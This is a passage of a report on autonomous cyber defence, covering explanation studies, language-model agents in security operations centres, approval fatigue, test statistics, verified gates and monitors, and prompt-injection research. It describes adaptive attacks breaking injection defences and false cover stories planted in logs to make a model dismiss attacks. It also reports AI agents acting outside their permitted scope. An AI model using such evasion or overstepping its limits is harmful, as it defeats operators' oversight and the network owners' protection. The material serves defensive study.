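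| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Mental effort (0–100) | Stated trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence bar, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

Richer explanations improved decisions but took more effort. Counterfactual explanations were the most tiring, and screens that mixed probabilities, reasons and counterfactuals confused participants. Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Showing a brief explanation first and more detail on request worked best, although its lead over counterfactuals in correct decisions was not statistically significant.

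Each participant handled only 16 alerts, so the experiment did not test the end of a long shift, when extra effort would matter most. Every participant received some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the confidence bar was better than no explanation. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the last column "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about how much participants trusted the AI. A high score would be a bad result if the AI were often wrong.

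A clear explanation can also make a poor system look good. *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (Revell, 2023) summarises several projects on explanation funded by the UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme. One produced a model for detecting malicious insiders, with a clear display that let users question its reasoning, but the model was bad at detecting them. Another concluded that evaluators must assess the quality of an explanation separately from the quality of the agent. Explanations may also help attackers, and a third project studied how someone might use them to reconstruct a model's training data.

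### Language models in working operations centres

The largest field study found that analysts used a language model to help with their own reasoning and seldom asked it to decide. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts put to GPT-4 over ten months, an average of only seven per analyst per month. A minority of analysts accounted for the sustained use. The most common request, at 31%, was for help understanding a command, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field. Only 4% of requests asked for a direct answer, according to Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4*. The analysts relied on the model cautiously, but queries alone cannot show whether they distrusted its verdicts or preferred to reach their own.

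*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the explanations for distrust. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university's security operations centre for about 14 months and built a language-model agent there. The agent gathers evidence about an alert and drafts the report an analyst must file. It can read the centre's systems but not change them. From the end of April 2026, experienced analysts could choose to use it, and six did.

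In the first four weeks, analysts used the agent on only three alerts. They were used to attaching screenshots from the original systems to their reports, but the agent gave the same information as text, which a language model could have made up. One analyst insisted on repeating every query by hand. In late May the researchers made the agent capture a screenshot of each page it consulted, and over the next nine weeks the analysts used it on 105 alerts.

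The agent's investigations were much the same as before, so this is evidence that something other than unreliability had held the analysts back. They had lacked a quick way to check the agent's work. However, the comparison was not controlled, because the researchers also revised the agent's instructions and changed the underlying model during the study, and the analysts had more time to get used to the agent.

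Analysts reused at least some of the agent's text in 91% of their reports, but they kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. Much of the disagreement came from local knowledge. The agent called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 concerned a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet, which is suspicious in general but ordinary at a university where students run their own machines.

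The agent and the analysts directly contradicted each other on seven alerts, and Banstola and colleagues judged that the agent was clearly wrong about one. That alert mentioned a known malicious program as background information, but the agent reported the program as present on the computer being investigated. A screenshot could confirm that the program was malicious, but not that it was on the computer. Screenshots therefore let analysts catch invented evidence, but not bad reasoning about real evidence.

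The analysts deleted the recommended action from 34 reports and never added one. The agent called an alert harmless 38 times, and the analysts never changed that verdict. Nobody independently checked these verdicts, so it is unclear whether the agent was right every time or the analysts relied on it too much. The analysts who used the agent most saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time per alert, compared with their own estimates of how long the work took by hand, but this saving is worthwhile only if the agent does not dismiss real attacks.

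*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of 25 people who work in security operations centres, found that over-reliance on language models was a central concern among them. A manager can measure the time lost to false alarms, but an attack that both the software and the analyst dismiss may go unnoticed for months.

### Trials with military users

The British programme also studied how service personnel might work with autonomous defenders. According to Frazer-Nash, the contractor Tulpa interviewed more than ten military stakeholders and built a console for managing agents in simulated scenarios. Users could set an agent's policy and level of autonomy, watch it work, correct it and review its actions afterwards. The project was meant to produce a roadmap from current practice to "full auto" defence. In May 2025, Frazer-Nash said military users had evaluated the prototypes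 to explore how different levels of autonomy could build trust and encourage adoption, but it gave no results.

Encouraging adoption is a different aim from calibrating reliance. To test calibration, the researchers would have to include scenarios where the agent is wrong and count how many users step in.

A NATO exercise in Estonia in 2022 used a better design. In *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, Blakely, Billings and colleagues describe six teams that each looked after a simulated local power grid while trying to stop the others from reaching their objectives. Half the teams, chosen at random, received a prototype defence agent. The researchers measured how long each team's systems stayed running and asked the teams about their experience. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but with three teams in each group, one unusually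 skilled team could decide the result. The trial mainly identified improvements to make, including to how the agent interacted with its operators.

### Approving hundreds of actions a day

An organisation that distrusts its software can keep a human in the loop, but the human may stop checking the proposed actions before approving them, a problem called approval fatigue. An operator who has to review 300 actions in an eight-hour shift has an average of 96 seconds for each. If 99% of the proposed actions are correct, an operator who approves them all without looking will be right 99% of the time. The operator gets little practice at refusing and may never hear which approvals were mistakes.

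People also tend to miss what they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images like those from a baggage scanner. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. At the 30% rate, an operator trying to catch the three wrongful actions in that day's 300 requests would miss about one. Approving commands is a different task from searching images, so this figure is only a rough guide.

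Operator fatigue also weakens the case for waiting for human approval. An operator who approves everything delays the response without preventing any wrongful isolations.

The simplest way to reduce approval requests is to ask only about actions that could do serious harm or would be hard to reverse. Technical limits can also replace many requests. Anthropic (2025) reported in *Beyond Permission Prompts* that its programming agent asked for permission 84% less often in internal use after the company confined it to certain files and network connections.

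Organisations can also measure whether operators still check the system's requests before approving them. Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage X-rays and record how many the screeners catch. A security operations centre could likewise insert plainly wrong requests, such as one to isolate a healthy payroll server, and block them even if an operator approves them. The share that operators refuse would show how much protection human approval provides.

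## Testing and protecting the defender itself

Operators who check a defender's requests will still miss some of its mistakes, so an organisation also needs evidence about the software itself. Ordinary tests can show that a defender seldom fails under test conditions, but an intelligent opponent looks for conditions in which it fails. Proofs give stronger evidence, and DARPA has shown that small, mathematically verified programs can hold off expert attackers. Such programs could restrict what a network defender can do, but no proof can show that the defender will distinguish data theft from a badly scheduled backup. In 2025, researchers broke all twelve of the published protections for language models that they examined.

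### How many tests are enough

Suppose a company will let an agent isolate servers on its own only if fewer than 1 in 10,000 attacks leads it to isolate the wrong one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, testers need so many trials that a system with failure rate p would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

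(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

Testing for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if the agent never fails, or about 47,000 if it fails once.

Nyberg and colleagues needed eleven days to run 134 attacks on their Swedish network, so 30,000 attacks would take almost seven years on the same equipment. On the smaller network that Du and Kiekintveld built, where an attack lasts eight minutes, they would take five and a half months. Each Swedish attack involved 240 decisions, but decisions within one attack depend on one another, so testers cannot count them as separate trials. A simulator is much faster, but its results apply to the simulated network. Whenever the developer retrains the agent or replaces its language model, testers must start counting attacks again from zero, unless someone can show that the change makes no difference.

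Large numbers of trials can also mislead. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a big collection of successful test attacks may be one attack repeated thousands of times. In the research Zorz describes, training on more attacks even left agents easier to hijack. If 30,000 trials contain only 300 distinct attacks, they support a claim of about 1 failure in 100.

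The formula also assumes that future cases will resemble the trials, and an attacker breaks that assumption. A defender that correctly handles 9,999 of 10,000 kinds of intrusion will fail against one intrusion in 10,000 if attackers choose at random. But an attacker who discovers the kind that the defender mishandles will use it every time, and may sell it to others. The failure rate then depends on how hard the weakness is to find, which random trials do not measure. A red team that knows the design can measure that difficulty by timing its successful attacks, as one did with BBN's APOD.

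DARPA started its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017 because testing before deployment was not enough for machines with learned components. The programme sought continual assurance, in which engineers gather evidence during design and keep updating it while the machine operates. It concentrated on vehicles, not networks. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) drew similar conclusions in *Assured Autonomy* from workshops held in October 2019 and February 2020. They wanted engineers to verify a system provisionally, then keep checking their assumptions and revising the design. They also described a circular problem, in which nobody can deploy autonomous systems at scale without assurance or complete the assurance without deploying them at scale.

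The workshops also identified a more basic obstacle, which was that new kinds of autonomous system had no clear requirements to verify. A program can check whether an agent has obeyed "Never isolate the payroll server on payroll night", but it can't check whether the agent has met "Isolate compromised machines", because nobody has a reliable list of the compromised machines.

### What a proof covers

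Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. DARPA's HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) examined whether such proofs would stop skilled attackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes its work on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. A red team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles, with full access to documents and source code. It found serious flaws in all of them and took control of the quadcopter in flight.

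The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and proved that it was free of memory errors, the kind of flaw in the image viewer described earlier. They also proved that it would discard every message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and would eventually act on every valid message that reached it. The red team had another six weeks with the source code and could not break in.

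The next test was harder because it assumed that part of the attack had already succeeded. The mission computer now ran seL4, a small operating-system core that its designers had proved correct and that can keep programs in separate compartments. The researchers put an unverified camera application in one compartment and gave the red team full control of it. The team destroyed the application while the quadcopter was flying but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. The helicopter also withstood the attack, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. In the talk *Towards Resilient Systems in an Increasingly Hostile World*, Fisher (2025) still presented the hardened platform as one that skilled red teams had been unable to compromise.

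A red team's failure over six weeks is modest evidence by itself, since a better team or one with more time might succeed. It carries more weight here because the proofs had already ruled out whole classes of attack, so the team was mainly testing whether the assumptions behind the proofs held. HACMS made substantial assumptions, including that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access, and the proofs offered no protection against radio jamming.

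Fisher and colleagues give an example of a failed assumption. In 2011 John Regehr's team reported 325 bugs in C compilers, including some in CompCert, which has a proof of correctness. CompCert's bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware. After about six processor-years of testing, CompCert's verified middle section had shown none of the errors that the team found in the same part of every other compiler.

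The main obstacle to formal verification has been the effort it takes. The seL4 core has only about 10,000 lines of code, which took two person-years to design and write. Proving it correct took another eleven person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof. The effort required is now falling. According to DARPA's *Ushering in the new era of cyber resilience* (2025), the tools are ready for widespread adoption, and the US Air Force is the first service to try them, on the MQ-9 Reaper drone. AI should make the proofs much less work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours.

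However, a theorem is itself a one-line statement of what to prove, whereas software needs a separate specification. Fisher and colleagues note that nobody can concisely define correctness for an operating-system core. In a network defender, engineers could specify the parts that check permissions, send commands and keep records, and prove them correct. They could not do the same for its judgement of whether an event is malicious, because no one has a complete definition of malicious activity. Topcu and colleagues similarly expected verification to remain statistical for the neural networks that vehicles use to perceive their surroundings.

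### Limits enforced outside the agent

When engineers cannot verify an agent's judgement, they can still prove something useful about it by putting a verified program between it and the network. HACMS did this for aircraft in its final phase. The researchers gave the helicopter a geofence, a program that overrides everything else on board to keep it inside a set area. They proved the geofence correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. In the closing demonstration, neither malicious software loaded by a disloyal technician nor an infected camera could make the helicopter leave that area.

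A network defender could have a similar gate. The agent would propose an action, and the gate would check it against fixed rules, then carry it out or refuse. Only the gate would hold the access rights, so the agent could not act without it. Suppose the rules let the agent isolate at most five workstations an hour and no servers. If the gate is correct and there is no way around it, even an agent under an attacker's complete control can isolate no more than 120 workstations a day. A program this simple is short enough to prove correct, or at least for several people to read line by line.

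The gate also reduces the testing needed. With the worst actions ruled out, the company may only need to know that the agent isolates the wrong workstation in fewer than 1 in 100 attacks. Showing this takes about 300 trials without a failure, a hundredth of the number needed for the servers.

The gate cannot determine whether a permitted action is sensible in the circumstances. It also relies on an inventory that lists which machines are servers, so an intruder who can edit the inventory can change which machines the rules apply to. Kephart and Chess gave a similar warning about policies in 2003.

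A more serious gap is that a gate restricts only what the agent does. If an attacker tricks the agent into missing an attack, the agent proposes no action and breaks no rule. The company could have analysts review every serious alert that the agent dismisses, but that would give them back much of the work the agent was supposed to save them.

### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

A monitor can warn when conditions no longer resemble those of the tests. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) presents a monitor built for Vanderbilt University's behaviour-tree agent, which defends the simulated CAGE 2 network.

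The researchers first ran the defending agent for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each of two familiar attackers, the direct B-line and the slower Meander. At every step they recorded the network state the agent observed, the agent's action and the state that followed. During operation, the monitor looks up the current state and action in this record. If the next state never followed them in the record, or did so too rarely, the monitor flags it as unfamiliar. The agent then restores the affected machine to a known safe condition.

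To see how often the monitor would interrupt normal operation, they ran another 1,000 episodes with each of the same attackers:

| What the monitor flags | Episodes with a flag, Meander | Episodes with a flag, B-line |
|---|---|---|
| Only changes that never occurred in training | 15 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
| Also changes with a probability below 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 782 of 1,000 |

Both attackers were familiar, so every time the monitor flagged a situation as new, it was a false alarm. The monitor worked well at the first setting but was useless at the next, and the experiment found no workable setting between them. The researchers kept the first, which treats any change as familiar if it happened even once in training.

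At that setting, when the attacker switched from Meander to B-line partway through an episode, the monitor raised a flag at the next step. The agent then restored the machine, switched to its policy for B-line and encountered at most two unfamiliar changes in the whole episode. Without the restoration, it stayed in unfamiliar conditions even after switching policies. In another test, the monitor again detected the switch promptly, but unfamiliar changes kept occurring because the agent had no policy for B-line.

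This is good evidence that a monitor can notice new behaviour in a small, closed environment. The simulator describes each machine in CAGE 2 with four bits. Only a small share of the possible combinations occurs, so a record of a million steps covers nearly all that do. In a real office, staff install programs and change their habits every day, and a monitor using a record of past conditions would soon flag much of this as unfamiliar. It would have the same trouble with false alarms as any other anomaly detector.

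A flag also shows only that conditions are new, and an agent may cope well with new conditions or fail in old ones. An intruder whose actions look like those in the training record will not set off the monitor. Samaddar and colleagues want agents to hand unfamiliar situations to human experts, but their agent responded to a flag by restoring a machine. On a real network, that would let an attacker interrupt services just by doing something odd. It would be safer to withdraw the agent's authority to act but let it keep advising until someone has looked at the situation.

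The group has since given its agent a component that infers the attacker's last move from what the defender saw before and after its own action (Samaddar, Neema and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*). It was highly accurate in CAGE 2, even when the attacker changed strategy. However, the researchers trained it on the attacker's true moves, which they took from the simulator. A company could get such labels from exercises with a hired red team, but not from real intruders.

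### Learning agents under manipulation

A network defender is an attractive target because it can disable accounts and disconnect machines throughout an organisation. It is also unusually exposed because it must read file names, emails and web requests that attackers may have written. Wayne Sok's worry about flawed agents in the US Army's networks applies to both trained agents and language models. Topcu and colleagues noted that attackers can exploit flaws in the ordinary software beneath an autonomous system, corrupt the data it learns from, or present inputs that it will misread.

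The clearest measurements of how badly a strong learning agent can fail come from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a program that plays better than any human (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat it. Millions of games against ordinary opponents had not revealed this weakness in KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tried three kinds of remedy (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new opponent trained against it.

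Researchers have put network defenders through much milder tests. Neither the slowed attacker that beat Cardiff's agent nor the altered one that caused problems for KEEP was trained against the agent it faced, so an attacker that was would probably do more damage.

Real attackers have a harder task than the opponent in the Go experiments, because they rarely get to practise against a company's defender thousands of times. But if a vendor sells the same agent to thousands of companies, an attacker can buy a copy and practise in private. A vendor should therefore have a red team train attackers against its agent before anyone else does.

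### Prompt injection

Defenders built on language models are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, which Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, defines as an attack through instructions embedded in content that an agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or the output of a tool. Dotterrer and colleagues explain that these attacks are hard to prevent because a language model receives everything as a single stream of text and has no principled way to separate the commands it should follow from the text it should only process. In an ordinary computer, by contrast, the hardware can keep program code apart from data.

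Developers have proposed many protections, and most did very well in their original tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined twelve of them, some meant to block injected instructions and others to stop users from making a model produce harmful material. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each protection. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original tests had found success rates near zero for the majority. For two of the protections, the rate rose from as low as 1% with a fixed list to above 95% with adapted attacks. More than 500 people also tried to defeat the protections in a contest, and between them they succeeded in every scenario.

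The result does not mean that an ordinary criminal would succeed nine times in ten, because Nasr and colleagues used a great deal of computing power and tested each protection by itself, whereas a company might combine several. They wanted to know whether each protection could be broken, not how little computing that would take. But the study does show that a protection's resistance to a fixed list of attacks is almost no guide to its resistance to someone who studies it first. An earlier study by Zhan and colleagues supports this. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), they got past all eight protections they tested, with success rates above 50%.

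Models themselves have since become much harder to manipulate. Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures, which VentureBeat and The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*) have reported. OpenAI's figure comes from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

| Model and setting | How often attacks succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
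| Claude Opus 4.5, test by the security company Gray Swan | 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, 63% with 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted programming task | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | By the 200th attempt, 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, programming | 7.03% with one attempt, 2.09% with extra safeguards | VentureBeat |
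| Claude Opus 5, test by Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, web browsing | 0% across 129 scenarios | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect injection | 2.87% | Cross |

The rows come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the models, but Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 on the same test. Results also depend heavily on the setting: Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a narrow programming task but gave way more than half the time when it operated a graphical interface. A company therefore needs test results for the work its own agent will do.

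Attackers also gain from repeated attempts. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would succeed 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that attackers fail in some scenarios however often they try. But the measured 63% is still far too high for a defender that reads an intruder's text all day. The single-attempt rate is a poor measure of the risk to such a defender, because each log entry an intruder writes can be another attempt.

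The most encouraging figure is the zero for Opus 5, but by the formula for trials, no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 2.3% in similar ones. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. PromptArmor, an AI security company, claims that attacks in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark succeeded against leading models from every provider. Such tests are more convincing when the attackers are independent. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition on indirect injection, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI.

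None of these figures comes from an agent defending a network. The closest measurement is Canale's, in which cover stories planted in log fields made a language model dismiss more attacks. Such stories expose a gap in the tests because they need not contain an instruction. A note describing the midnight copying as an approved backup is false evidence, and a model that ignored every injected command might still treat it as true. To catch the lie, the defender has to check the claim against a source that the intruder cannot edit, such as the company's register of planned work.

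Limits outside the model also help here, because they don't depend on the model noticing the attack. CaMeL, for example, uses ordinary code around the model to restrict what untrusted data can influence. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports on an extension for groups of agents that pass work to one another, as the agents in Tsegai and colleagues' alert system do. No attack succeeded in one benchmark. In another, the agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer of their tasks than with separate safeguards on each agent. That loss is small, but the design still has to be tested against attackers who adapt to it, as the twelve earlier protections were.

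A simpler precaution is to separate reading from acting. The agent that reads raw logs can be given no power to change anything, like the one Banstola and colleagues built for their university. It would send the gate only a choice from a short list of commands, such as "isolate this workstation". An intruder who deceives the agent could still cause a wrong choice, but could not add a command to the list.

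### When the agent oversteps without an attacker

AI agents acted outside their permitted scope in 2026 security evaluations, so assurance has to cover harm the agent initiates as well as harm from an opponent who misleads it. The gate, the activity records and the off switch should run on machines where the agent has no permissions, since it could otherwise change them while working. Test networks need the same barriers as live ones.

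Testers should also count an agent's blocked attempts to break the rules as failures. If an agent tries to isolate a forbidden server and the gate blocks it, a test that measures only damage would record a success, even though only the gate prevented the harm. The attempt shows that the agent does not keep to its limits by itself, and counting it gives testers a warning before the agent finds a case that the rules do not cover.

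Any evidence applies only to a particular version of the agent, with particular rights, on a particular kind of network. Topcu and colleagues wanted every assurance argument to state such conditions. A company could go further and have the gate withdraw the agent's authority whenever one of these conditions changes, until the agent passes its tests again. This is practical when only workstations are at stake, because 300 trials at eight minutes per attack take 40 hours. The company could repeat them after every update, using new attacks each time.

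## What research was funded and what is now proposed

Realistic test networks, red teams and proofs are expensive, and a company that pays for them gains only part of the benefit, so governments have paid for much of the research. When Dowse's call for more investment appeared in 2018, the Australian government had already promised up to A$50 million for trusted autonomy, but the research centre it set up concentrated on vehicles, ships and aircraft. From 2021 the British government funded research on autonomous network defence, which produced more than 100 projects and some early trials. Money was scarce for some parts of the problem, but the record only weakly supports Dowse's inference that the field needed more investment because it had fallen short.

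### Australia's centre for trusted autonomy

The Australian effort began in July 2015 with an invitation-only symposium. Alex Zelinsky, then the country's chief defence scientist, recalled it in the foreword to *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Scholz and Reid, 2018), the book that contains Dowse's chapter. The defence department's science organisation paid to make the book free to read and hoped that it would speed up Australian research, so a call for investment suited the book. Autonomy had evidently disappointed in other fields besides cyber defence. Zelinsky looked back on a century of predictions about robots and asked, "so where are all the robots?" He suggested that perhaps they could not cope with unpredictable surroundings, or were not smart enough, or people could not trust them.

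Dowse's request was partly granted before readers saw it. The editors dated their preface March 2017, and in July the government announced a cooperative research centre in which companies, universities and the Australian Department of Defence would work together. The centre would receive A$8 million a year, up to A$50 million over seven years, to develop "intelligent military platforms", according to the department's *$50 million for Industry and Defence to work together on Trusted Autonomous Systems* (2017).

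The Australian Department of Defence's *First Defence Cooperative Research Centre Formed* (2017) lists the centre's first three projects, which Thales, BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin were to lead in the maritime, land and aerospace domains respectively. None of the money for these projects went to network defence. Industry contributions could bring the centre's total worth to more than A$121 million, according to iTnews' *Defence gets its autonomous systems CRC*. The centre opened in mid-2018 and also received money from the state of Queensland and directly from the armed forces, according to *Current Initiatives & Opportunities* by its chief executive, Scholz (2021).

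After six years the centre had delivered 23 projects, and some of its products had found buyers. Defence Connect reports that Athena AI, which interprets camera images for military users, had attracted several million dollars in investment and military orders. A system that shares out radio frequencies was becoming part of a large air-defence project. This account comes largely from the centre's next chief executive, Glen Schafer, and none of the projects it describes defends a computer network. Schafer said the lack of established requirements for assurance and accreditation had been a challenge, so the centre wrote its own guidance, including a code of practice for autonomous vessels.

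The department's scientists made their main contribution to autonomous network defence by building the CybORG simulator, which they released in 2021.

### Two British programmes

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, put £33 million into a programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* names six projects, called nodes, on functionality, regulation, resilience, trust, verifiability and security. The trust node was a £3 million project, according to National Technology News' *Universities get £3m to bring trust to autonomous systems*. The programme cost about half a percent of the £6.6 billion the government had separately committed to defence research over four years. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, a review for the programme's coordinating hub, found that the armed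 forces' trust in such systems was underdeveloped and that researchers had gathered little evidence about it.

The security node (TAS-S), at Lancaster and Cranfield universities, ran from 2020 to 2024 and studied how to secure autonomous machines, mostly drones and vehicles. Its *Final Report* (2024) describes methods for navigating without GPS, generating encryption keys from the way a swarm of drones moves, and inferring an unknown drone's purpose. The node produced 62 publications, contributed to an international standard on the ethics of autonomous vehicles and led to Mindgard, an AI security company. Some of this work could help to protect an autonomous network defender from manipulation, but the node did not try to build one.

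Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, made that attempt through its Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme. Frazer-Nash, the consultancy that led the development of the agents, sometimes called it a three-year programme, but its *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2023) places October 2023 in the third of four years, which dates the start to 2021. One early contract, worth £951,581 over six months, went to Frazer-Nash in September 2021, according to the government's procurement website, Contracts Finder (2021). Dstl's *Serapis Tasking Form* (2021) calls the task "Autonomous Decision Making for Cyber Defence". The contract was for research into ways to coordinate several agents and evaluate their decisions. The coordination work was to cover how the agents dealt with one another, not how people dealt with them.

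The programme focused on responding to attacks. According to Cambridge Consultants' *Pioneering AI cyberattack response for the UK military*, one contractor was asked to build agents that decide what to do about anomalies, going beyond software that only spots them. The long-term aspiration was "Full Auto" defence, but the formal goals listed in Frazer-Nash's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2025) were more modest. One was a demonstrator that could respond to attacks by itself in a military context, the only goal that required a working defender. The others were better skills among British suppliers and an understanding of what machine learning could and could not do for cyber defence.

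Dstl also sensibly used different contractors to build the agents and to test them (QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*). QinetiQ then wrote a six-phase blueprint for testing such agents, in which evaluators repeatedly estimate the main risks and gather evidence to reduce uncertainty about them (QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps*). A future buyer could use this method with any agent, including one built on a language model.

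According to GovConExec, the programme had generated more than 100 research projects with industry by its end, and many had reached early trials. In February 2025 Frazer-Nash said several concepts were ready to support human defenders. In July it won a two-year follow-on contract, and its *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025) gives the aim as mature research on situational awareness, for human users or future teams of humans and AI. Situational awareness, which Dowse called visualisation, leaves the decisions to people. With this contract, Dstl is therefore funding a nearer goal than "Full Auto".

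| Programme | Public money | Main subject | What reached users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian centre, from 2018 | Up to A$50 million over seven years, plus state and military funds | Vehicles, vessels, aircraft and radio spectrum | Image-analysis software with military orders; spectrum software for an air-defence project |
| UKRI security node, 2020–24 | Part of a £33 million programme | Securing drones and vehicles | Contribution to a standard; a new company |
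| Dstl programme, 2021–25 | £951,581 for one early six-month contract | Agents that defend military networks and equipment | Early trials; concepts to support human defenders |

More recently, British public funding has shifted towards assurance. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026) has invited proposals for cybersecurity research based on formal methods. It cites AI's growing ability to find and exploit flaws, and points to DARPA's HACMS programme as proof that verified software can withstand attack. Verified software would also mean fewer intrusions for a network defender to handle.

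### What Dowse asked for

Dowse reasoned that extra staff alone would not keep pace, so staying ahead of attackers would require a competitive advantage, most likely from trusted autonomy. Because trusted autonomy had not met expectations, Dowse concluded that it needed greater investment.

The request does not include a sum, a recipient or a date. The five needs give researchers some direction, and Dowse wanted researchers to work where the return on investment would be greatest. But the chapter does not estimate the return on any of the five or compare it with other kinds of security spending. For the most ambitious aim, removing the human from the loop, Dowse said the department would need both money and a refined, continually tested understanding of the risks to its missions and systems, which it would have to develop itself.

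Some of Dowse's evidence suggests that ordinary measures were working. The department detected about as many suspicious events in 2015 as in 2014, but the number that turned out to be incidents fell by 25%. Dowse could not be certain of the cause but thought better blocking at the internet gateway was largely responsible. The chapter also cites official Australian advice that over 85% of intrusions can be prevented by four basic measures: allowing only approved programs to run, patching applications, patching operating systems and restricting administrators' privileges. Dowse replied that the threat was growing and the department had to stay ahead of it. That is a fair reason to prepare, but it does not show that autonomy research would protect the department better than applying the basic measures more thoroughly.

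### The proposals from CETaS and CSET

Five years later, Lohn and colleagues gave a much more detailed account of what was missing. They wrote for the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Over three months they reviewed the literature, experimented with CybORG and interviewed 23 specialists in Britain, the United States and Australia. They found nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally.

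They drew six requirements for a trustworthy system from the interviews. It should cope with new threats (adaptability) and with networks that differ from the one it trained on (transferability). It should record its decisions and the reasons for them (auditability), give operators an accurate picture of events and of its own performance (observability), and let them redirect or stop it (directability). Its owners must be able to protect it from theft and tampering (security).

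Engineers already know how to build much of what auditability and directability require. The US Army's specification for Project Griffin, for example, includes an audit trail and a kill switch. Adaptability, transferability and resistance to manipulation are much harder, as the CAGE contests, the Swedish test and the attacks on language models have shown. None of the six requirements has a numerical threshold, so two evaluators could disagree about whether a system meets them. Lohn and colleagues recognised this and asked policymakers to set initial targets.

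The recommendations fall into two groups. To nurture the field, governments should pay for larger and more realistic simulators, provide ranges for training and testing, help organisations share data, develop and attract skilled people, and offer prizes in competitions. To guide it, they should find out where autonomy helps most, set priorities, decide how trustworthy an agent must be for each level of authority, and investigate whether good defenders need equally good attackers to train against.

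One argument for larger simulators was that the best agents were still small. Lohn and colleagues counted 20,938 parameters (adjustable numbers) in all the neural networks of the agent that won CAGE 2. An agent that had beaten experts at the video game Dota 2 had 159 million, about 7,600 times as many. They acknowledged that a larger network is not always more capable, but the gap showed how little computing anyone had yet applied to the problem.

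Their measurements also suggest that realistic test networks are scarcer than computing power. On their hardware, the CAGE 2 simulator took about 3 milliseconds to process each action, and the agent took about 1 millisecond to choose the next, so a million training steps would take about 70 minutes. On the Swedish network, where the agent acted every 30 seconds, a million decisions would take almost a year. Paying for more computing would therefore do little to speed up realistic tests, which would need many copies of a realistic network and people to maintain them.

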